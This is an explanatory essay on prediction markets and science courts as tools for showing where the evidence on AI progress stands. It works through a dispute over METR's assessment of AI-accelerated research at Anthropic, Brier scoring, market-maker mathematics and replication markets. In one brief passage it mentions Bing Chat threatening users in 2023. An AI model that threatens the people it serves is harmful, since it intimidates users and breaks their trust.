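# Prediction markets and science courts as ways to show the state of the evidence on AI

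## Why the state of the evidence on AI is hard to read from outside

Prediction markets and science courts are institutions for showing where the evidence on a disputed question stands. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price shows how likely the traders collectively think the event is. In a science court, experts who disagree argue over stated factual claims at a public hearing before a neutral referee. The hearing produces a list of what both sides accept, what they dispute and what current data cannot settle. Both institutions are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where informed people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

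In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in the same weeks the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. A sceptic of such scenarios wrote that METR's report "is missing too much".

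### Where an outsider gets stuck

Some of the experts in this dispute may not be contradicting each other. METR worked from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). Mother Jones noted that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar metric. Anthropic may have sped up while OpenAI barely did, or the two in-house indices may behave differently, and a reader without access to either company's data can't tell which.

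In the argument over what caused the acceleration, too, nobody has made the two sides state their claims in the same terms. Some sceptics attribute the acceleration to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power, while METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause it. Both can be right, since a company also buys computing power to run experiments and to run its AI assistants.

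The evidence is also hard to read from outside because AI companies control access to some of it. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records and staff, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) they disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument, but it would have let other people take part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going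 faster. This is a serious reason, but outsiders cannot judge how much of the hidden material it covers without seeing that material.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and will instead give chosen evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have access close to that of the company's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions but not reveal what was removed. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that both companies choose their reviewers.

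Inside access turns up things that a reader of public documents would miss. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much AI development was accelerating. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

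Few informed speakers have no stake in the matter, so readers can't easily get around these problems by trusting a neutral party. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that month and, according to Salvaggio (2026) in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models, and one co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Two of those who publicly doubted the findings work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they spoke for themselves. Articles even describe the basic relationship differently. Salvaggio called the report "commissioned by Anthropic", whereas KSL described an invitation and an unpaid review.

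Last, people rarely state the facts apart from their views on policy. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, moves from METR's findings to a warning against policies that would "ban AI progress in crucial domains like biomedicine", and to support for laws that keep humans in control of AI development. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues urged California's governor to veto an AI safety bill, arguing in part that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. People can agree on that factual claim and still disagree about the bill, but those who read the claim in a request for a veto will tend to judge the two together.

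### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Lofgren's letter is part of a wider debate about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In 2024 seventeen researchers, among them Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered that setting that standard too high can prevent the evidence from ever being produced.

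Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence depends on who produces it and under what incentives. Companies publish selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on how it came about. Lawyers advise firms not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff may later find the memo. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and a technology can be in use for a long time before its first disaster. So a legislature that waits for proof of harm before it requires companies to document and disclose is waiting for documents that nobody has a reason to write. Casper and colleagues also noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They complained that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies, though the article has carried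 a general note about unlisted affiliations since October 2024.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, report incidents or submit to outside risk assessments. The paper concedes that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, since those rules produce the evidence. The argument is weakest on the burden of process rules. The paper calls the downside of registering a few systems unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is a judgement rather than a measurement, and some of its 15 proposals require much more than registration. It also grants that the information might lead to stricter rules later,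 and replies that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025, and by then the two sides were closer. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance". His group wants credible evidence that can inform action, and it wants policy to produce that evidence faster through more disclosure by companies, outside testing before release, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. The other side wants much of this too. The two sides now disagree mostly about how long to delay substantive limits while the evidence is still thin.

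Anyone who sets a standard of evidence, high or low, also needs a way to tell when the evidence meets it. Bommasani proposes scientific consensus, with the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, as a starting point. He expects consensus to be hard to reach because the field is so divided. A legislator who has to vote in the meantime needs an account of the current disagreement.

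### Five tests for a transparent state of the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) defines "evidence transparency" as publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind a conclusion, so that readers can form their own views without trusting the investigator's judgement calls. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects that this would let companies learn from one another's safety work, let outside scientists take part in setting standards, and let everyone see which evaluators are good. She also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

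Publishing the evidence would still leave a newcomer with a great deal of reading and no idea of where informed opinion lies. A transparent state of the evidence, in the fuller sense needed here, has to pass five tests:

1. Agreement: it shows which factual claims people on opposing sides accept.
2. Likelihood: it puts a probability on each claim they dispute.
3. Reasons: it gives the evidence and the arguments behind those judgements, in enough detail for a reader to check them.
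4. Change: it keeps a dated record, so that anyone can see when opinion moved and on what news.
5. Accountability: it names who made each judgement and makes that person or body bear some cost for being wrong.

The dispute over Anthropic does badly on most of these tests. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and OpenAI's researchers also found AI assistance valuable, but a reader has to piece this common ground together from a post on X, a company report and the press. The redactions harm it most on the reasons test. On change, Mother Jones described fears of rogue superintelligence shifting from perhaps a decade away to the next few years, but this is a journalist's summary of a mood, with no record behind it of who believed what and when.

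Statements about likelihood may be the hardest to read from outside. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 40%. If neither event happens in that time, nobody will be able to tell how wrong he was, or whether he was wrong at all.

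### How to score a probability

A probability forecast replaces a phrase like "a reasonable chance" with a number, so people can check many forecasts together against what happened. The first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The Brier score rolls calibration and informativeness into one figure. For each question, take the gap between the forecast *p* (from 0 to 1) and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all *N* questions:

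Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose four people forecast the same ten events, of which seven happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% on all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 100% on all ten | No | 0.30 |
| Cleo | 50% on all ten | No | 0.25 |
| Dev | 100% on five, all of which happen; 40% on the other five, of which two happen | Yes | 0.12 |

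Ann's score is the sum of seven squared gaps of 0.09 and three of 0.49, divided by ten. Ben expected the right outcome seven times out of ten but still did worse than Cleo, who committed to nothing, because each confident miss added a full point to his total before averaging. Ann and Dev are equally well calibrated, but Dev scored better by distinguishing the sure things from the doubtful ones.

Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. If Ann believes 70% but reports 90% to sound bolder, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 if she reports 70%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

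Judging forecasters by their record works only on questions that get a definite answer, and one answer tells you very little. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens may have been careless or just unlucky. Comparisons are fair only between people who faced the same questions, or equally hard ones. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, since no past data exist to calibrate the estimates. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores might not carry over to an event without precedent, so a good record on such frequent, short-term questions does not refute them. It does show whose forecasts deserve attention on questions of that kind, and AI has plenty of them.

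### The two institutions

A prediction market turns such forecasts into a price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by more than 20 points during 2027, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders jointly put the chance at roughly 30%. Anyone who thinks that is too low can buy, which pushes the price up, but they will lose money if the index stays flat. A market therefore does well on likelihood and change, because the price is a probability that moves with the news, and on accountability, because traders lose money when they are wrong. It does poorly on reasons, because many different arguments could lead to the same price, and an outsider cannot tell whether the traders know something or are copying one another. The price also does not separate what everyone accepts from what they dispute. Finally, the contract needs written resolution criteria,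 the rules that fix which outcome counts as yes, who decides and when. These are fairly easy to write for a published index and much harder for a claim like "AI caused the acceleration".

A science court could take up that last claim. One expert advocate would argue that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025, and another would argue that spending on computing power explains it. Each would question the other's evidence in public, while a referee enforced the procedure without ruling on the science. The advocates would have to agree early on whether they mean training compute or all compute, which might itself narrow the dispute. The court would then list the claims both sides accept, the claims they dispute, and the claims that present data cannot settle, and keep all of these separate from the question of what governments should do. This would show where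 the experts agree and the reasons for their views, which is where a market is weakest. But the court would not assign probabilities to the disputed claims, and an advocate who turned out to be wrong would lose some reputation at most. The list would also describe the evidence only as it stood on the day of the hearing, so the court would have to reconvene often to keep up with a field that changes month by month.

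## How a prediction market turns beliefs into a price

The contract on the Epoch Capabilities Index pays $1 if the index rises by more than 20 points during 2027. Before anyone trades, whoever lists the contract has to write the resolution criteria. These need to specify whether the starting figure changes if Epoch recalculates its old scores halfway through the year, whether a model counts if only a few selected customers can use it, and who decides the outcome if Epoch stops publishing the index.

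Events that nobody measures are harder to define. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) includes a forecasting tournament question about whether Japan and China would have a "significant lethal confrontation" in the East China Sea region before 2014. A trader has to know how many deaths make a confrontation significant. If the criteria don't specify a number, the price is partly a forecast of how the judge will interpret them.

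### Trading through an order book

The exchange creates contracts in pairs. If one person will pay 30 cents for a yes contract and another will pay 70 cents for a no contract, the exchange takes the dollar and gives each their contract. At resolution, it pays the whole dollar to whichever of them was right. The exchange earns its money from fees and has no stake in the outcome.

Large real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a public list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the book for the index contract shows people willing to buy 200 yes contracts at 28 cents and 500 at 27 cents, while others will sell 100 at 31 cents and 400 at 33 cents. Esther thinks the true chance is about 40% and wants 300 contracts straight away. She buys 100 at 31 cents and 200 at 33 cents, paying $97 in all. The best bid is still 28 cents, but the best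 offer is now 33 cents, so the gap between them, called the spread, has widened to 5 cents. A website might report the price as 33 cents (the last trade) or 30.5 cents (the midpoint of the spread), though on a busy market the two hardly differ.

Esther can sell before the end of 2027. If a new model scores unexpectedly well in June and buyers push the price to 55 cents, she can get $165, a profit of $68. If she holds on, she gets $300 or nothing once the judge applies the criteria. Because people can sell early, they have a reason to trade on each piece of news as it arrives, which keeps the price current.

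### A formula that always trades

An order book works only if someone is willing to take the other side of a trade. On a question that interests only a dozen people, Esther might find no offers. With an automated market maker, a sponsor puts up some money and a formula sets the price for any quantity at any time, so Esther can always trade.

The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which is the most common market maker of its type according to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016). It keeps one running total:

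C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here *y* is the number of yes shares sold so far, *n* is the number of no shares, and *b* is a constant that the sponsor picks at the start. A share is a contract that pays $1. Anyone who buys shares pays the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of yes is the derivative of C with respect to *y*, in other words the cost per share of the next sliver of a share:

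price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The price of no has e^(n/b) on top instead, so the two prices always add up to $1.

If *b* is 100, then before the first trade *y* and *n* are both zero, C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3, and a yes share costs 50 cents. Farid believes the event has an 80% chance, so he buys yes shares until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes 138.6 shares, because e^(138.6/100) is 4 and 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8. C rises from 69.3 to 160.9, so he pays $91.60, or about 66 cents a share on average. He collects $138.60 if the event happens, for a profit of $47, and loses his $91.60 if it doesn't.

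Then Grace, who thinks the probability is 60%, buys 98.1 shares of no for $28.8, which lowers the price of yes to 60 cents. If nobody else trades, the three parties end up as follows.

| | Price of yes moves | Result if yes | Result if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 50% to 80% | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |
| Grace | 80% to 60% | −$28.8 | +$69.3 |
| Sponsor | 50% to 60% overall | −$18.2 | +$22.3 |

The sponsor's result depends only on the opening and closing prices. According to *LOPMM* (2026), the sponsor loses *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the true outcome's closing price to its opening price. If the event happens, the loss here is 100 ln(0.6/0.5) = 18.2, whether the price moved from 50% to 60% in these two trades or in a thousand.

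The traders' results follow the same pattern. Farid's gain is 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 and his possible loss is 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6. Each is the difference between two logarithmic scores. A logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and like the Brier score it is proper. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes the market as a standing forecast that anyone may replace. A trader who replaces it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one, so they gain or lose the amount by which their change raised or lowered the score.

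That gives Farid a reason to be honest. He believes the probability is 80%, so he expects to gain the most, $19.3, by moving the price to 80%. He would expect to gain $16.7 if he stopped at 70% and $14.8 if he moved it to 90%.

The sponsor loses the most when traders become certain of the truth and push the price all the way to it. That loss is 100 ln(1/0.5) = $69.3, no matter how many people trade or how much they know. For a question with *n* possible answers, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss as b ln n if every answer starts at the same price, which would be $230 for ten answers. A sponsor who already thinks the event is unlikely can reduce the expected loss by opening the market at their own estimate. If the price opens at 10%, the sponsor could lose $230 if the event happens, but a sponsor who believes the 10% estimate expects to lose at most $32.5.

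The value of *b* determines how far a trade moves the price. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a play-money market with *b* at 250, where buying 100 shares moved a price from 50% to just under 60%. With *b* at 100, the same purchase would have moved it to 73%. A small *b* lets one confident trader swing the forecast, while a large *b* costs the sponsor more and can stop the price from reaching the probability traders believe is right.

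### Why anyone trades

A careful buyer who is offered a contract at 30 cents should wonder what the seller knows. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that fully rational people who start from the same assumptions, and whose only reason to trade is private information, will not trade at all, because each takes the other's willingness to trade as bad news. On an order book, one side's winnings are the other side's losses, and both sides pay fees. Hanson accepts that betting in such markets seems irrational for most of the people who do it.

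People trade anyway, some for fun, some out of loyalty to a candidate, and some because they overrate their own judgement. Economists call these people noise traders, and the money they lose attracts better-informed traders. Others want insurance, like an investor who buys contracts that would pay out if AI progress stalled. A sponsor can also pay for the information directly. Farid's expected profit of $19.3 comes from the sponsor's subsidy, so he can expect to make money even if every other trader is as careful as he is.

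Noise traders help fund a prediction market, but they also move the price. Dana and colleagues cite 2008 research that found liquid real-money markets can attract naive traders just when important news arrives, and that prices then move further from what the evidence supports.

Too little trading causes more familiar trouble. The spread widens, the last trade may be weeks old, and an empty book puts off the next visitor. The best test of how much this matters comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it and ran experiments on its own volunteers along the way. In the third season the team randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of two play-money markets on the same 147 questions, one with an order book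 and one with Hanson's formula. Atanasov and colleagues report average Brier scores of 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the LMSR. (They use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared gaps for yes and for no. On a yes-or-no question it gives double the score defined earlier, so that always answering 50% earns 0.5.)

The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's trading period. By the time questions closed, the two markets performed almost equally well. The link with the number of traders is weak, and the volunteers chose which questions to trade on, so something else about the unpopular questions may explain it. But the link is in the direction Hanson predicted, and it matters for AI, where a contract about one laboratory's result on one safety test would probably attract dozens of traders rather than thousands. A sponsor who wants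 a usable price on such a question should expect to pay for a market maker.

### When a price is a probability

People routinely read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that theory supports only a much weaker conclusion. In his model, each trader has a limited budget and cares only about expected profit. Anyone who thinks the contract is worth more than its price therefore spends their whole budget on yes, and everyone else spends theirs on no.

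In a market of 1,000 such traders with $100 each, the price might settle at 30 cents. Yes and no contracts come in pairs, so traders must buy equal numbers of each. Three hundred people spending $30,000 at 30 cents get 100,000 yes contracts, and 700 people spending $70,000 at 70 cents get 100,000 no contracts. The price therefore shows only that 30% of the traders put the chance above 30% and the rest put it below. If the 300 believe 35% and the 700 believe 2%, the average belief is 12%. If the 300 believe 95% and the 700 believe 28%, the average is 48%, but the price is still 30 cents. In this model, a 30-cent price is compatible with any average belief between 9% and 51%.

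Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied by changing the assumptions about traders. Few people stake all they have on a contract they think is slightly underpriced. Most dislike risk, and bet more as the price moves further from what they believe. If they weigh gains and losses in proportion to their wealth (economists call this logarithmic utility), the price equals the average belief, weighted by each person's money. Under this assumption, in the crowd where 300 people believe 35% and 700 believe 2%, each of the 300 stakes about $26 of their $100, and the price settles at 12 cents, the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices were usually close to the average under a broad range of other assumptions too.

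Their traders are more like real people than Manski's, so the reply succeeds for everyday purposes. It also shows how much the price depends on who has the money. If each of the 300 optimists had $1,000 instead of $100, the price would rise from 12 to 29 cents without anyone changing their mind. The usual defence is that accurate traders grow richer and so gain more influence over the price, but that takes many resolved questions. On a new real-money exchange, wealth mostly reflects what people earned elsewhere. Activity is also concentrated among a few traders. In the market that Dana and colleagues studied, ten of the 535 traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered.

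A trader's circumstances outside the market also affect what they will pay. Someone whose savings are in AI companies might pay 35 cents for a contract on an AI slump that they think has a 30% chance, because the payout would offset some of their losses. Hanson notes that no one can separate such a person's beliefs from their needs by watching their bets alone.

Market prices have often done well against the alternatives. Hanson lists the Iowa Electronic Markets, which came closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons on US presidential elections, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. But election polls measure how people would vote today, so beating them is a modest achievement for a forecast. Prices can also be more accurate than an alternative and still be badly calibrated. In the Dana study, events priced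 between 41% and 50% during the first half of the time a question was open happened only about a quarter of the time.

### Markets against pooled forecasts

On a forecasting platform, people state probabilities instead of trading. The platform combines their forecasts into one and scores each person's forecasts once the outcome is known. The Good Judgment Project called this a prediction poll, and its experiments are the most careful comparison of prediction polls with prediction markets.

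*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes the first large test. Over two seasons of the IARPA tournament, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues had more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, randomly assigning them to trade in an order-book market or to answer polls alone or in teams. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that teams had up to 15 members and that the researchers left out the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers, whom they had moved to a separate group. The market was more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest at the start of long questions. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best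 Bet in Crowd Prediction*.

The groups differed in more than method, because team members could share information and traders worked alone. Dana and colleagues removed that difference by questioning the traders. In the tournament's third year, 535 people in an order-book market had to state their probability before each order went through, so the prices and the stated beliefs came from the same people with the same information. Prices had an average Brier score of 0.227 over 113 questions. A plain average of the stated beliefs did much worse, at 0.283. Using only the most recent fifth of the statements lowered the score to 0.249, and giving more weight to people with good records lowered it to 0.217.

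One further step took it to 0.210. The researchers pushed the pooled probability *p* away from 50% by replacing it with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into 84%. The rationale is that each forecaster holds back because they have seen only part of the evidence. If many people with different evidence all lean the same way, the case is stronger than any one of them thinks. The team had set these adjustments from other forecasters' results in earlier years, so they weren't fitted to the answers.

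The gap between 0.227 and 0.210 could be luck (*p* = 0.15). But averaging the price with the pooled beliefs also gave a score of 0.210, and this improvement on the price alone was too consistent across questions to put down to chance (*p* = 0.004). The traders therefore knew things that the price didn't reflect. Orders that nobody took up don't seem to explain this, because the researchers found that adding the beliefs attached to them made no difference. Atanasov suggests that people are poor at judging when they know more than others, so they make their large and small bets at the wrong times.

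Prices were more accurate than pooled beliefs close to resolution, but less accurate earlier on or when the spread was wide. The study's estimates imply that the two methods would be equally accurate about three months before resolution on a question with almost no spread.

By the fourth season, the team had switched its markets to the LMSR and had enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared the scores of four crowds on 136 questions. Lower scores are better.

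| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, weighted and recalibrated | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls' lead over the markets was no longer statistically significant, and some of that lead came from how the forecasts were calculated. When the researchers moved the superforecasters' market prices further from 50%, using a setting they could have chosen in advance, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. Much of the markets' apparent weakness in the earlier experiment was therefore probably a weakness of order books with few traders. The choice of forecasters made a far larger difference than the choice of method, and with both methods the small selected crowd beat one three times its size. Superforecasters partly chose their own group, so the comparison between their market and their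 polls is less reliable than a fully randomized one.

Among ordinary forecasters, rankings were more consistent from one season to the next in the polls (a correlation of 0.38) than in the markets (0.20), which matters for accountability. Market earnings depend more on luck because a single large bet can largely determine a trader's result for the season.

All of these traders used play money. They competed for a place on a leaderboard and a chance to become a superforecaster, and they received a gift card regardless of how well they did. Atanasov admitted that nobody had tested whether real money and thousands of traders would put markets ahead again. The limited evidence from real-money betting suggests a small advantage at most. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel et al., 2010) found that betting markets on American football were only slightly more accurate than polls, though football fans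 see betting odds everywhere and may repeat them when polled.

Forecasts made by software can add information to a market price, as people's stated beliefs can. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents an AI system that was slightly less accurate than the market consensus on one benchmark, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave more accurate results than the consensus alone. Someone who wants the best available estimate on an AI question should therefore average market prices with direct forecasts.

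### What a price leaves out

Even the best probability estimate doesn't show how much evidence went into it. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, imagine two people forecasting tomorrow's weather. Bob, who has spent the day studying radar images, puts the chance of rain at 80%. Carol, who has glanced out of the window, puts it at 10%. Anyone who knew how they made their forecasts would mostly follow Bob, but you can't tell from the two percentages that he has more evidence.

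For events that repeat, the paper's remedy is to ask a second question. Suppose a coin may be bent to any degree. Someone who has never seen it tossed and someone who has seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will both give heads a 50% chance. But they should give different answers when asked how likely the next two tosses are to match. The first person should say about two thirds, because the coin may well be heavily bent one way or the other, while the second should say about a half. Two tosses are enough to score both answers. But the year 2027 will happen only once, so nobody can score traders in the index contract this way.

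Even if we knew how much evidence people have, we would not know what it is. If the index contract climbs from 30 to 45 cents in an afternoon, one buyer may be betting on AI assistants and another on extra computing power, the two explanations that divided METR from its critics. To find out which buyer has the better argument, an observer has to get both to explain their reasoning.

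## How well prediction markets have done on scientific questions

The questions in the IARPA tournament were mostly about politics and world affairs. The best test of prediction markets on science comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants to see whether they get the same result. It is easy to write a contract on a replication because, unlike many scientific disputes, it ends on a known date with a yes-or-no answer.

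### Betting on replications

Anna Dreber, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, and her colleagues ran two rounds of prediction markets, in 2012 and 2014, on psychology experiments that a large project was repeating. The first round had 47 traders and the second had 45. Camerer and colleagues ran markets on experimental economics studies in 2016. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports markets on papers from those two journals. Forsell and colleagues (2019) added markets on Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments.

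*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of all four, which had nearly the same design. The organisers recruited mainly academics, through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter, and gave them the original papers, the replication plans, and each replication's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Participants first answered a survey asking how likely each study was to replicate, then traded for about two weeks against Hanson's automated market maker. The organisers supplied the tokens used for trading and later exchanged winnings for money, so traders could earn money by being right but could not lose their own.

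A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Gordon and colleagues counted a closing market price or an average survey answer of 50% or more as a prediction of success. The survey figures include only people who went on to trade.

| Markets | Studies | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber, 2015) | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
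| Experimental economics (Camerer, 2016) | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer, 2018) | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 (Forsell, 2019) | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

(Dreber's own paper reports 29 correct out of 41. The pooled analysis leaves out one study that had no usable survey forecasts.)

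The 50% accuracy expected from random guessing is a low standard for judging these markets, because simple strategies can beat it. In the economics project, betting on success every time would have got 11 out of 18 right, the same as the market. Across all four projects, someone who knew only whether most studies in each would succeed or fail, and predicted that outcome for every study, would have got 62 right, or 60%.

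Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Of the 31 studies priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 priced at 50% or more replicated. The average price implied a 63% chance of replication, but only 49% of the studies replicated. Some of this error may come from the replications themselves. In the first psychology project and the economics one, they had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported. Published effects tend to be inflated, so a few of the failures may have been real effects that the replications missed.

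Results also varied between rounds. *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a blog critique of these markets, split Dreber's data and found that about nine in ten prices were on the right side of 50% in the first round and barely half in the second. The critique treats this as a reason to distrust the method, but the first round was probably easier, since it had 15 studies with borderline statistical evidence and the second had six. The accuracy of a rule based only on the strength of the original evidence also fell, from 81% to 42%.

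### Markets against surveys

Surveys are cheaper to run than markets, so anyone paying for forecasts needs to know whether markets are more accurate. The markets got seven more studies right than the surveys, but that gap could easily be luck (*p* = 0.29). The markets' advantage was clearer when Gordon and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. The average distance was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey averages, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* < 0.001).

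This measure favors the markets, though, because it uses the plain distance instead of the squared distance in the Brier score, which makes it an improper scoring rule. Someone who believes a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects an average distance of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they would tend to score better even if they contained no extra information. When Gordon and colleagues treated each survey answer as a vote for or against replication, which also produces more extreme numbers, the surveys' average distance fell to 0.39.

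A newer experiment had similar results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave each trader $50 to bet on whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making would replicate, with 64 traders in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Sixteen of the 28 experiments replicated. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly (64%). The market's forecasts were closer to the outcomes, with an average distance of 0.40 against the survey's 0.46. Its Brier score was also slightly better, at 0.22 against 0.24, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.415).

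Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that such a small improvement justifies the extra cost of a market. They also criticize all these comparisons for running the survey first. People might answer a survey more carefully when they know they are about to trade, and they might trade better after writing down their opinions. Finding out would require randomizing the order, which no one has done yet.

The timing of the trades suggests that traders mostly relied on opinions they already held. In the pooled data, 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour of trading and 90% within a week, after which prices fluctuated without becoming consistently more accurate. For claims from COVID-19 preprints, trading may even have made prices slightly less accurate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market that opened each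 contract at a price calculated from the original paper's statistics. On 29 replications, those opening prices were right 22 times, the survey averages 21 times and the closing prices 20 times. These differences are too small to mean much, but there is no sign that trading helped.

The opening prices were based on the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. A simple rule would be to bet on success whenever the p-value was below 0.005 and on failure otherwise. This rule is free and takes a minute to apply, and *Predicting Replication Outcomes* calculates that it would have got 74 of the 103 studies right, one fewer than the markets.

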